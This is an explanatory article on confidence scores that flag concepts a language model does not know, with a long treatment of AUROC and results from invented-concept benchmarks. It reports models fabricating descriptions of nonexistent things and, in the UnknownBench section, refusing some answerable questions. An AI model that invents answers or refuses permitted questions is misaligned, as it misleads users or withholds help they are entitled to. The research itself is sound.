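# Comparing confidence measures for detecting novel concepts in language models

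## What it means for a language model to know a concept

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It answers questions about people, places and technical terms using information stored in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. When asked about something that training never covered, the model often answers anyway, in the same confident tone. Researchers have proposed several kinds of score meant to detect such answers, and they compare the scores on lists of concepts that a model does and does not know.

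In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, where the "Delta Air train crash" happened. There was no such crash. The name is an invented concept, meaning a made-up term that refers to nothing, and their software had assembled it from pieces of real event names. Gemma placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

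The wording of that reply doesn't distinguish it from a true one about a real accident, so a user would like a confidence score beside it. A system builder can also use the score to choose what the system does next. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) lists four options for when confidence is low: fetching documents, letting the model reason longer, passing the question to a larger model, or declining to answer. The first three take time and money, and the last annoys anyone whose question the model could have answered, so the builder wants to save them for the questions that need them.

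Web search solves part of the problem. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with search often decline to describe invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. But when a search for a rare concept returns a few pages, the assistant may still fabricate an answer. Some settings where errors are most harmful, such as health care and national security, may not allow web search.

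### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) defines language modelling as predicting how likely each token is in a given context. The model takes the text so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

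Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the answer can change from run to run. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values make sampling favor the most likely token more.

Whether a study counts a model as knowing something can depend on whether it uses greedy decoding or sampling. Suppose someone asks where an athlete was born, and the model gives the right city a probability of 0.4, a wrong city 0.35, and spreads the rest over other answers. Greedy decoding returns the right city every time, while sampling returns it in about four runs out of ten. Chen and colleagues would count this as knowledge because they require only a correct greedy answer. They chose that rule because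 it takes little compute and is reproducible, but they acknowledge that another decoding method might produce a better answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, would not count it as knowledge, since they sample eight answers at temperature 1 and require more than half of the gradable ones to be right.

The two approaches disagree less often than this example suggests. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama models gave identical responses across decoding settings only 34% of the time, but the labels based on those responses agreed 85% of the time.

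### Three senses of "novel"

A novel concept is one on the "not known" side of a test. Tests differ in what the concept has to be missing from.

A concept may be absent from a model's training text. Most developers do not publish that text, so researchers search a substitute. Jung and Gonen used Dolma v1.7, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded any generated name with an exact match in any of four capitalisations. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. OLMo-7B, one of the models they tested, was trained on Dolma, but for Gemma or Llama, zero matches in Dolma is good evidence of absence, not proof. The collection also stops in 2023, and exact matching misses spelling variants ("constantflow element" for "constant flow element"). When they rechecked a subset of their concepts, a web search flagged 4.6% as existing, and 6.9% had variants in Dolma. Removing these did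 not change their findings.

A model may also fail to learn a concept that appears in its training text. Kim and colleagues call such information underlearned. The model gets the answer wrong whether the information is underlearned or absent, so wrong answers don't distinguish the two. A model may also have stored a fact but be unable to recall it. Calderon and colleagues test storage by giving a model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They test recall with questions without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions, for example by asking where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

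Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages, only slightly less than the 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of those from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. So a wrong answer about a rare concept is weak evidence that the weights contain nothing about it, at least for large recent models and topics Wikipedia covers.

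Finally, a concept may be absent from an attached memory, which some systems keep outside the weights so that a user can add facts during a conversation. Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, built such a system around a model that handles both text and images, and tested it on a mix of people, places, technical items and invented terms. A concept counted as known if Mouchon had taught it to the system and as novel if not, regardless of what the weights held.

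Hallstatt, an Austrian village popular with tourists, will have appeared many times in a large model's training data, so the model can describe it. If nobody has taught Hallstatt to the system in this session, the village is known in the weights but novel to the memory. When the model is asked whether it knows Hallstatt, a confident "yes" is correct about the weights but counts as a mistake under Mouchon's labels. Those labels also count an invented term as known if someone has taught it to the system, even though it appears in no training text. A score based on the weights and a score based on the memory therefore measure different things, and a study that ranks both against one set of labels favours the score that matches those labels.

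The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) uses more formal terms and defines three nested boundaries: what humans know, what a model's parameters hold, and what the model gets right on every prompt tried. Invented concepts fall outside all three. A fact that the model has stored but cannot reliably recall falls inside the second boundary but outside the third. The scheme has no boundary for an attached memory, so it cannot represent the Hallstatt case.

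### Familiarity and factual reliability

A model can recognise a concept and still get facts about it wrong. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models from the Bielik family about famous, obscure and invented athletes. The small models mostly identified the famous athletes correctly but added false achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

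Familiarity means that the model recognises the concept, and factual reliability means that its statements about the concept are correct. Brzezinka sampled five answers for each of 42 famous athletes. Under strict grading, the largest model (11 billion parameters) got all five right for 19 athletes. The smallest did so for none, although its internal activations distinguished famous names from invented ones. A model can also fail to recognise a name without making an error, as when it replies that it has no record of a "Delta Air train crash".

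A good measure of familiarity may therefore not measure reliability well. A system could use it to decide when to run a web search, as for a question about "Roman Lewandowicz", a name that Brzezinka made up, but the measure would not flag Lewandowski's imaginary title.

### How studies decide what a model knows

Researchers must sort concepts into known and novel before they can test a confidence measure. Studies do this in several ways, each with its own errors.

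The easiest way to decide whether a model knows a concept is by the concept's fame, or by its frequency in a corpus, which is closely related. Brzezinka treated well-known entities as known and compared them with obscure ones, such as lower-league athletes and small villages, and with fabricated ones. Jung and Gonen counted a real concept as common if it had at least 500 matches in Dolma and as rare if it had 15 or fewer. But fame is relative to the model. When Brzezinka ran the same Polish lists on two Gemma 4 models, they gave fully correct answers for only 3 and 7 of the 42 "known" athletes, and the larger model declined to answer in all five samples for 7 of the 42. The models probably didn't know many of those athletes in any useful sense, so a confidence measure would have been penalized for correctly giving them low scores.

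One way to test whether a model knows a concept is to ask it to recall facts about it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity it doesn't know, or miss the attributes tested while knowing others. Discarding the middle cases also removes the entities that are probably hardest to classify with any confidence measure, so scores on the remaining entities probably overstate how well the measure works.

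Whether a model counts as knowing something depends partly on how many ways a study asks about it. Kim and colleagues count knowledge as accessible if any rephrasing, instruction or decoding setting produces a correct answer. More attempts can only move a question from inaccessible to accessible, so their count of inaccessible knowledge is an upper bound. In their tests, the labels settled after about ten paraphrases. Calderon and colleagues instead require success on all four of their recall questions, so one awkward question can make a known fact count as unknown.

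A study can also let the model explain the concept in its own words and have a judge grade the explanation. This comes closest to what a user sees, but the label then depends on the judge. Brzezinka used another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the judge, with either strict instructions or softer ones that forgave omissions and cut-off sentences. On the same answers from the largest Bielik model, the strict judge passed 19 of the 42 famous athletes and the softer judge passed 33. Outright errors by the softer judge looked rare. A manual check of 615 verdicts found two odd ones, and in one of these the strict judge was at fault because it had accepted the claim that the sprinter Ewa Swoboda won a European indoor title in 2018, when no championship was held.

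The remaining way is to teach the concept, as Mouchon did. The experimenter then knows for certain what went into the memory and doesn't have to guess about training data. But the label doesn't account for what the weights already encode, so Hallstatt is labeled novel even though the model may have learned about it in training. The label can also overstate what the system can use. Mouchon's memory lookup is deliberately cautious, so it can miss a stored fact when a question is phrased in distant synonyms.

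### The confidence measures and where the question came from

A confidence measure assigns each concept or answer a number that is meant to be higher when the model knows it. Verbalised confidence is a rating the model writes when asked how sure it is, for example from 0 to 100. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Chen and colleagues, for instance, ask the model whether it can answer a question and take the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" before it writes anything. Sample agreement measures how similar several sampled answers are, on the theory that a model with nothing to recall will invent something different each time. Other measures use the network's internal activations as it processes the question, often with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. An external detector scores novelty with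 a separate model or index rather than using the tested model's own confidence. Researchers usually rank these measures by AUROC, the chance that a random known concept gets a higher confidence score than a random novel one.

Much of this work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic. The study is dated now, and its largest model had 52 billion parameters, but its set-up still shapes the field. The team trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they know the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times marked "I know" and 10 times marked "I don't know".

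On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864, where 0.5 is chance. On a story-completion task that its training had not included, the AUROC was 0.606, and it rose to 0.853 once training covered that task. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before a question about it raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%. The model could now find the answer in its prompt, which is another way to know something without having it in the weights.

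Kadavath and colleagues also worried that the model might have learned which questions are hard for everyone. They compared two models of equal size with different training data, using only questions that one answered correctly and the other did not. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. So the predictions carried some information about the particular model. The gaps are small, though, at about six percentage points, and general difficulty may well account for most of the remaining variation in the predictions.

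Researchers still use the share of correct samples as a label. For example, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) computes it from 20 answers per question. Researchers have also built on the training idea. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that its method brought models of several sizes to an AUROC of about 0.75, including one that started at 0.601. This AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so it reflects factual reliability, not familiarity.

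## How AUROC scores a confidence measure

A rating out of 100, a word probability and a count of matching answers are in different units, so researchers can't compare them directly. They can compare the measures using AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", because it depends only on the order in which a measure ranks the concepts. AUROC comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists as the chance that a reader finds a random diseased patient's scan more suspicious than a random healthy patient's. For a confidence measure, it is the chance that a random known concept gets a higher confidence score than a random novel one.

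### Counting pairs

Suppose a model rates its confidence in eight concepts from 0 to 100. It gives the four known concepts 90, 80, 80 and 60, and the four novel ones 80, 70, 40 and 30. Pairing every known concept with every novel one makes 16 pairs. A pair scores one point if the known concept has the higher rating, half a point if the ratings are equal, and zero otherwise.

| Known concept's rating | Against 80 | Against 70 | Against 40 | Against 30 | Points |
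|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 80 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| 80 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3½ |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The points add up to 13 out of 16, so the AUROC is 0.8125, or about 0.81. If K is the score of a random known concept and N is the score of a random novel one, then AUROC = P(K > N) + ½ P(K = N). Statisticians have used the same quantity for decades as the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic, which tests whether values in one group tend to exceed values in another.

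AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so dividing all eight by 100, squaring them or taking their logarithms would leave it at 0.81. A researcher can therefore compare a verbalised rating and a log-probability in the same table.

### The area under the curve

A working system needs a threshold, a score above which it treats a concept as known. With the threshold at 75, three of the four known concepts pass (scoring 90, 80 and 80), and so does one of the four novel concepts (scoring 80). The true positive rate, the share of known concepts that pass, is 0.75. The false positive rate, the share of novel concepts that pass, is 0.25.

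Every threshold gives two such rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots each pair as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls from 100 to 0, the curve runs from the bottom left corner, where nothing passes, to the top right, where everything does. The threshold of 75 gives the point a quarter of the way across and three quarters of the way up.

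The area under this curve equals the share of points in the table. Each time the threshold drops below a novel concept's score, the curve moves right by a quarter, since there are four novel concepts. Its height at that moment is the share of known concepts that score higher than this novel concept, because those have already passed the threshold. Each novel concept therefore adds a strip to the area that is a quarter wide and as tall as that share. Adding up the strips averages the share over all the novel concepts, which gives the share of correctly ordered pairs.

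In the example, the strips for the novel concepts at 70, 40 and 30 have heights of 0.75, 1 and 1. At 80, one novel and two known concepts pass together, so the curve climbs diagonally from 0.25 to 0.75. Its average height there is 0.5, the same as counting one known concept as ahead and giving half credit for each of the two that tie. The four heights average 0.8125, as before.

### Ties

Half credit for ties matters for verbalised confidence, which produces many ties because models favour a few round numbers. It matters little for measures that rarely produce ties. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) asked GPT-4, then among the strongest models, for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 on twelve sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values and gave 0.9 on half the questions. The token probabilities of Llama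 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, took 1,456 different values on the same sets.

The rule for ties can change the AUROC substantially even when only a minority of pairs tie. In the main example from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated brain scans from 109 patients on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". About a tenth of the pairs tie. Half credit gives an AUROC of 0.893, while counting ties as losses would give 0.84 and counting them as wins 0.95. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attribute the difference between 0.893 and 0.911 to the coarse scale, because the straight-line calculation tends to understate what the reader could distinguish when there are only five or six categories.

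Papers don't always say how they score ties. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained models to attach one of five phrases to an answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They define AUROC as the chance that a random correct answer lands in a higher bin than a random incorrect one, and don't mention ties. Taken literally, this definition would give 0 to a model that attached "high confidence" to every answer, whereas standard software counts each tie as half and would return 0.5. The researchers also sorted the continuous scores of competing methods into five bins, so that every method had an equally coarse scale. Binning discards the order within each bin, which probably lowered the competing methods' AUROC somewhat.

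Shrivastava and colleagues broke ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to each confidence. They were computing a different score, which averages accuracy over every possible share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 1 and gets them all right, and gives the other half 0.5 and gets half of those right. To answer 75% of the questions, the system has to split the second group. Without a way to break ties, it has to answer everything and is right 75% of the time. With noise, it picks half of the second group at random and is right about 83% of the time. For GPT-4, adding noise raised this score from 78.8% to 80.5%. In an AUROC calculation, noise would order each tied pair at random, so the average over many repeats would match the AUROC computed by giving ties half credit.

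Shrivastava and colleagues call this selective-accuracy score "AUC", a name many other papers use for AUROC. Random confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, but its selective accuracy equals the share of questions the model answers correctly, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. GPT-4's selective accuracy of 80.5% is therefore a modest gain over random confidence, and its AUROC on the same questions was 0.65. Llama 2's token probabilities had a higher AUROC, 0.74, but a lower selective accuracy, 73.1%, because Llama 2 answered far fewer questions correctly.

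### Values below 0.5

A model that is as confident about novel concepts as about known ones gets an AUROC of 0.5, however high that confidence is. Overconfidence alone can't push the value lower. A value clearly below 0.5 means that novel concepts usually score higher than known ones.

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) found a reversal of this kind between right and wrong answers. Small open-weight models picked answers to multiple-choice questions, and Phalod then asked each model whether its own answer was correct, taking the probability of "True" as the confidence. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, scored 0.363 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. In about 64% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher confidence. A second wording of the check gave 0.372, so the result isn't due to the phrasing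 of one prompt. When Hager and colleagues ran a similar self-check with Ministral 8B on questions about social situations, it scored 0.491, which is close enough to 0.5 that chance could easily account for the dip.

A reliably reversed score is still useful, since multiplying it by −1 turns an AUROC of 0.36 into 0.64. Some papers therefore report the larger of AUROC and 1 minus AUROC, which is often called folding. Folding makes most sense for measures whose direction nobody can predict. For example, a unit inside a network might be more or less active for known concepts, and either pattern would help to separate them from novel ones.

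But folding also raises the scores of useless measures, because it turns an AUROC that falls below 0.5 by chance into one above 0.5. Suppose a measure orders four known and four novel concepts at random, with no ties. Its ordinary AUROC averages 0.5, but its folded AUROC averages 0.675 and is at least 13/16 one time in five. With 50 concepts on each side, the folded average is still about 0.55. Readers therefore have to compare folded values with these higher baselines.

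Folding can also make an unusable measure look usable. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, TinyLlama's self-check scored 0.525, so its ranking was slightly better than chance, but on TruthfulQA its ranking was clearly reversed. The folded values would be 0.525 and 0.637, which would make the check look weak on ARC-Challenge and passable on TruthfulQA. A user with a new question wouldn't know whether to trust or distrust a high score. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the direction before they see the test data, either from the meaning of the score (a higher probability of "Yes" should mean more knowledge) or from a separate set of concepts. They should then report any test value below 0.5 without folding it.

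### Ranking without calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so about 60 of 100 answers given with a confidence of 0.6 should be correct. AUROC doesn't measure this. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that a model could be perfectly calibrated by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. A model that is right 70% of the time would always state 0.7, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because all the pairs tie. Conversely, halving every confidence from a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged.

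Two common scores measure what AUROC omits. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A confidence of 0.9 contributes 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Hager and colleagues left it out because it requires several choices about the bins and needs numerical confidences, while a phrase like "high confidence" has no obvious numerical value.

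Ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. Phalod compared the self-check with a simpler score based on the average probability of the words in the chosen answer. For Qwen 1.5B on ARC-Challenge, the self-check raised AUROC from 0.557 to 0.765, but the Brier score worsened from 0.272 to 0.287 and the calibration error more than doubled, from 0.119 to 0.272. A constant confidence of 0.5, which carries no information, gets a Brier score of 0.25. Both measures had worse Brier scores than that, even though the self-check put about three quarters of the pairs in the right order.

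Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) convert raw scores into expected answer quality by fitting a curve to a separate set of graded answers. They constrain the curve to preserve the order of the answers, so this kind of conversion does not change the ranking and cannot fix a measure that ranks badly.

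### Thresholds and rare novel concepts

AUROC combines all possible thresholds, but a system uses only one. For example, two measures might each be tested on four known and four novel concepts. Both order seven of the eight concepts perfectly, but measure A gives the remaining concept, a novel one, the highest score, while measure B gives the remaining concept, a known one, the lowest. Both order 12 of the 16 known-novel pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75.

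Suppose a hospital wants to catch every novel concept. With measure B it can do so with one false alarm, but with measure A it would have to flag everything, because one novel concept scores higher than all the known ones. A company that runs a general chatbot may care more about never refusing a question that the model could answer. With measure A it can catch three of the four novel concepts without a false alarm, but with measure B it can't catch any, because a known concept has the lowest score. Which measure is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which AUROC doesn't take into account.

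AUROC also stays the same, apart from random variation, whether novel concepts make up half of the test or a hundredth of it, because it compares one novel concept with one known concept at a time. But the numbers of correct and false alarms depend heavily on that share. Suppose a detector flags 90% of novel concepts and wrongly flags 10% of known ones. If the scores for novel and known concepts follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.965, which most papers would call excellent. On a test with 5,000 known and 5,000 novel concepts, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones.

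Suppose people send the same system 10,000 questions and only 1% concern a novel concept. The detector flags 90 of the 100 novel concepts and 990 of the 9,900 known ones, so 92% of its 1,080 alarms are false. With the same bell curves, a stricter threshold that catches only half of the novel concepts gives about 50 correct alarms and 51 false ones.

The share of novel concepts also affects calibration. If 80% of the concepts that score 0.8 on a balanced test are known, well over 80% of concepts with that score will be known where novel concepts are rare. A builder who calibrated the score on the balanced test would have to adjust it before using it there.

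Some researchers add a score that reflects the mix of targets and non-targets, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of targets that the alarms catch. Vashurin and colleagues used both this area and AUROC to test how well confidence picks out unsupported claims in biographies written by language models. One method had almost the same AUROC for Mistral 7B in English and Jais 13B in Arabic, 0.74 and 0.73, but its precision–recall areas were 0.46 and 0.30. They don't explain the difference. The share of unsupported claims may not be the only cause, since precision also falls when a few supported claims rank among the most suspicious. A user acting on the alarms would have noticed the difference, though the AUROC values are nearly equal.

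### Two targets with the same name

Most of the pairs so far have matched a known concept with a novel one, so their AUROC measures how well confidence tracks familiarity. Many papers instead pair a right answer with a wrong one, as in the TinyLlama and GPT-4 results above. AUROC then measures how well confidence tracks factual reliability.

Psychologists have separate names for a similar pair of quantities. In their experiments, a person might judge whether a patch of an image came from a picture they had just glimpsed, and then say how sure they are. The type 1 ROC curve shows how well the person distinguishes patches that were in the picture from patches that weren't. The type 2 curve shows how well the person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their mistakes. *How to measure metacognition* (2014) defines the type 2 hit rate as the proportion of correct trials with high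 confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate as the same proportion for incorrect trials. *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes that the area under the type 2 curve has the practical advantage of being unaffected by a person's general preference for high or low ratings. *How much can children see and report about their experience*, a study of what children take in from a brief glance at a scene, uses the area under the type 1 curve to measure perception and the area under the type 2 curve to measure insight into that perception.

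AUROC is a type 2 measure when it scores how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When it scores how well confidence separates known concepts from novel ones, it is closer to type 1, because the label describes the concept and is fixed before the model answers. Research on language models often doesn't distinguish the two clearly. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* reports a type 2 AUROC but describes values above 0.7 as an ability to distinguish "known and unknown information", which the calculation doesn't test.

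The eight ratings from the start of the section show how far apart the two values can be. Suppose the model answers one question about each concept. Among the known concepts, it is right about one of those rated 80 and the one rated 60, and wrong about the other two. It makes up an answer for each of the four novel concepts. That gives two right answers, rated 80 and 60, and six wrong ones, rated 90, 80, 80, 70, 40 and 30. These make 12 pairs and earn 6 points, so the ratings score 0.5 for right against wrong answers, compared with 0.81 for known against novel concepts.

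Abstention widens the gap. Suppose the model replies that it has no record of the novel concepts rated 40 and 30, and the grader marks those replies as right. The low ratings were sensible, but they now belong to right answers, so the AUROC for right against wrong falls to 2 out of 16, or 0.13. The AUROC for known against novel concepts is still 0.81. A researcher who pairs right answers with wrong ones has to decide how to treat abstentions, and that choice can reverse the result.

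Even two studies that both use right and wrong answers may not be comparable. Free-text answers are often partly right, so researchers grade them on a scale and choose a cut-off for "correct". Vashurin and colleagues object that this choice has been "quite arbitrary" and makes results from different papers incomparable. The labels can also differ within a single table. Phalod also tested a score based on the total probability of an answer's words, instead of the average per word. The total sometimes selects a different answer, so Phalod grades that score on its own set of right and wrong answers, while the self-check and the per-word average share another set. For Qwen 7B on ARC-Challenge, the self-check's 0.886 and the total's 0.753 were therefore measured on different sets of answers, which may explain part of the gap.

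## Tests that ask models about invented concepts

With invented concepts, researchers don't have to decide how many errors a free-text answer may contain and still count as correct. A model that lists the symptoms of a disease that doesn't exist has made them up, so researchers only have to check whether the model described the concept or abstained, either by declining to answer or by saying the concept was unknown. An invented concept should also be novel to every model, whereas a large model may know an obscure footballer whom a small one doesn't.

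The known side of the test still needs real concepts. A model that declined every question would never fabricate anything, and would be useless.

### UnknownBench

In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) present UnknownBench, a collection that includes paired questions about invented and real concepts. They took made-up animals, foods, countries, medicines and sports from an online fantasy name generator and put them into hand-written questions. For example, "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" is paired with the same question about France. They also replaced one noun in ordinary questions with an invented word, so that a question about the orange stuff on sushi became one about the orange stuff on a "Wazzasoft". UnknownBench also includes questions with false premises but no invented concepts, such as a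 request for a reason why human blood is colourless.

Across all the sets, including the false premises, GPT-4 refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. Refusals can serve as a crude confidence measure, low for refused questions and high for answered ones. By this measure GPT-4 has an AUROC of 0.765, with half credit for the many ties. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused about 7% of both kinds of question, for an AUROC of 0.50. The chat version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, refused 25.5% of the unanswerable questions and 10.1% of the answerable ones, for an AUROC of 0.58. The extra training made refusals somewhat selective, but the model also refused slightly more of the answerable questions.

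Liu and colleagues separately asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, how confident they were about answering each question. Most models gave higher ratings to the answerable questions, but the ratings were often too high. Claude 2 was right on 42% of the real questions it rated 8 and 13% of those it rated 3.

### Building names that look real

A model might decline to discuss "Eprurg" just because it doesn't look much like the name of a country. To make invented names that could pass for real ones, Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench by recombining pieces of real names.

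To invent technical terms, their software cuts words at common prefixes and suffixes and joins the start of one to the end of another. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". The software then replaces half of the words in a real term with these blends or words from other terms, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

Names of events, creative works and places need a different method because they tend to pair a stock phrase with something more specific. The software collects phrases that recur across many names, such as "Methods in" and "Battle for", and rarer pieces, such as "Intelligent Human" and "Wagner". It then joins them into names like "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference and "Battle for Wagner" for a historical event.

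Recombination often produces concepts that already exist. Jung and Gonen discarded candidates that they found in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens. Most of these were not chance matches, since 83% appeared at least three times and 18% appeared more than a thousand times. After removing some of the names that reused the same stock phrase, they had 62,411 concepts (36,901 terms and 25,510 names).

A string missing from the corpus may still refer to something, and a web search flagged 4.6% of a subset of the concepts as possible cases. Leaving those concepts out changed no rate by more than 1.12 percentage points, so they can't account for the differences between models, which reach tens of points.

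Oddness is harder to rule out. Two fluent English speakers rated 110 of the invented concepts and 22 rare real ones for how well-formed and how specific they seemed. The invented concepts scored 2.64 out of 5 for specificity, and the real ones scored 3.62. The other comparisons found no statistically significant difference, but with so few real concepts they could easily have missed one. The two raters also barely agreed on which technical terms looked well-formed. Some of the invented concepts are plainly strange, such as "vibrator third palatalization" and "triathlon at the Shooting Championships".

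Jung and Gonen found that seven open-weight models fabricated more often about invented concepts whose text a language model assigned a higher probability, and about those that more closely resembled the real concepts they were derived from. The correlations are weak, at about 0.2, but have the same sign in all seven models. A benchmark with more convincing names would probably produce higher fabrication rates, so PhantomBench's rates depend partly on how it generates names.

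Other names have the opposite problem, because they describe what they refer to. A model that places the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" in Melbourne has made a sensible inference from the name, although no such festival exists. Counting this as the same kind of error as an invented train crash in North Tarrytown seems a bit harsh.

### What counts as a fabrication

Jung and Gonen ask whether each concept exists, what it means, when it arose or happened, and where. The last three questions presuppose that the concept exists. For some of the terms, they also ask about the origin of the word, its practical uses and its relation to other concepts.

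Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each reply abstains. Its instructions define an abstention as a reply that expresses uncertainty, questions the premise, asks for context or answers a corrected version of the question. The fabrication rate is the share of replies that do none of these. To check the judge, four people labelled 120 of the replies. The judge agreed with any three of them at least as well as the fourth did.

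The judge scores only how a reply treats the invented concept, so a reply labeled an abstention can still contain fabrications about something else. Mistral 7B's reply about the "Delta Air train crash" described it as not widely known, then gave an account of a collision involving an airport shuttle train in Los Angeles. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented claims in 17% of them. The fabrication rates therefore understate how often a user who trusted every cautious-sounding reply would be misled.

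A model can also swap the invented concept for a real one without telling the user. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", one model described the real death-inducing signaling complex. The judge counts this as a fabrication, even if the description is accurate.

### How often models fabricate

Jung and Gonen ran six open-weight models on the full benchmark and 17 others on parts of it. Averaged over all questions, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%, although they are similar in size. The six models together fabricated on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. Excluding Gemma lowers these rates to about 10% and 23%, so the other models still fabricated roughly twice as often on questions about meaning.

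The table gives fabrication rates, in percent, on a subset of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 33 | 12 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 40 | 22 | 31 |
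| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 37 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |

When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified only 7% of the terms as real, but it explained the meaning of 40%. This means it defined at least 33% of the terms that it did not classify as real. So a fabricated definition doesn't show that the model mistook the concept for a familiar one. The model may have had some indication that the term was unfamiliar and still answered the question as asked.

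Presupposition can't fully explain the fabrications. "When did it first emerge?" presupposes that a term exists just as much as "What does it mean?", yet Llama 3.1 8B fabricated a date for 1% of the terms and a meaning for 26%. It even said that a term exists more often than it gave a date for one. Jung and Gonen suggest that open-ended questions are easier to answer with an invention because many replies would sound plausible, while a date has to be specific. Consistent with this, their questions about word origins, uses and related concepts also drew more fabrications than those about dates and places.

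Newer Gemini models don't consistently fabricate less. Gemini 3.5 Flash fabricated less than 2.5 Pro on every kind of question, but 3.6 Flash fabricated more than 3.5 Flash on all but the existence question. When asked what invented names of events, works and places referred to, 3.6 Flash described 31% of them, compared with 19% for 3.5 Flash.

Larger models don't consistently fabricate less either. In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication mostly fell as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. For invented names, the rate on "where" questions fell from 33% to 16%, then rose to 43%. Llama 3.3 70B also fabricated more than Llama 3.1 8B on most questions, but the two come from different releases, so something other than size may be responsible.

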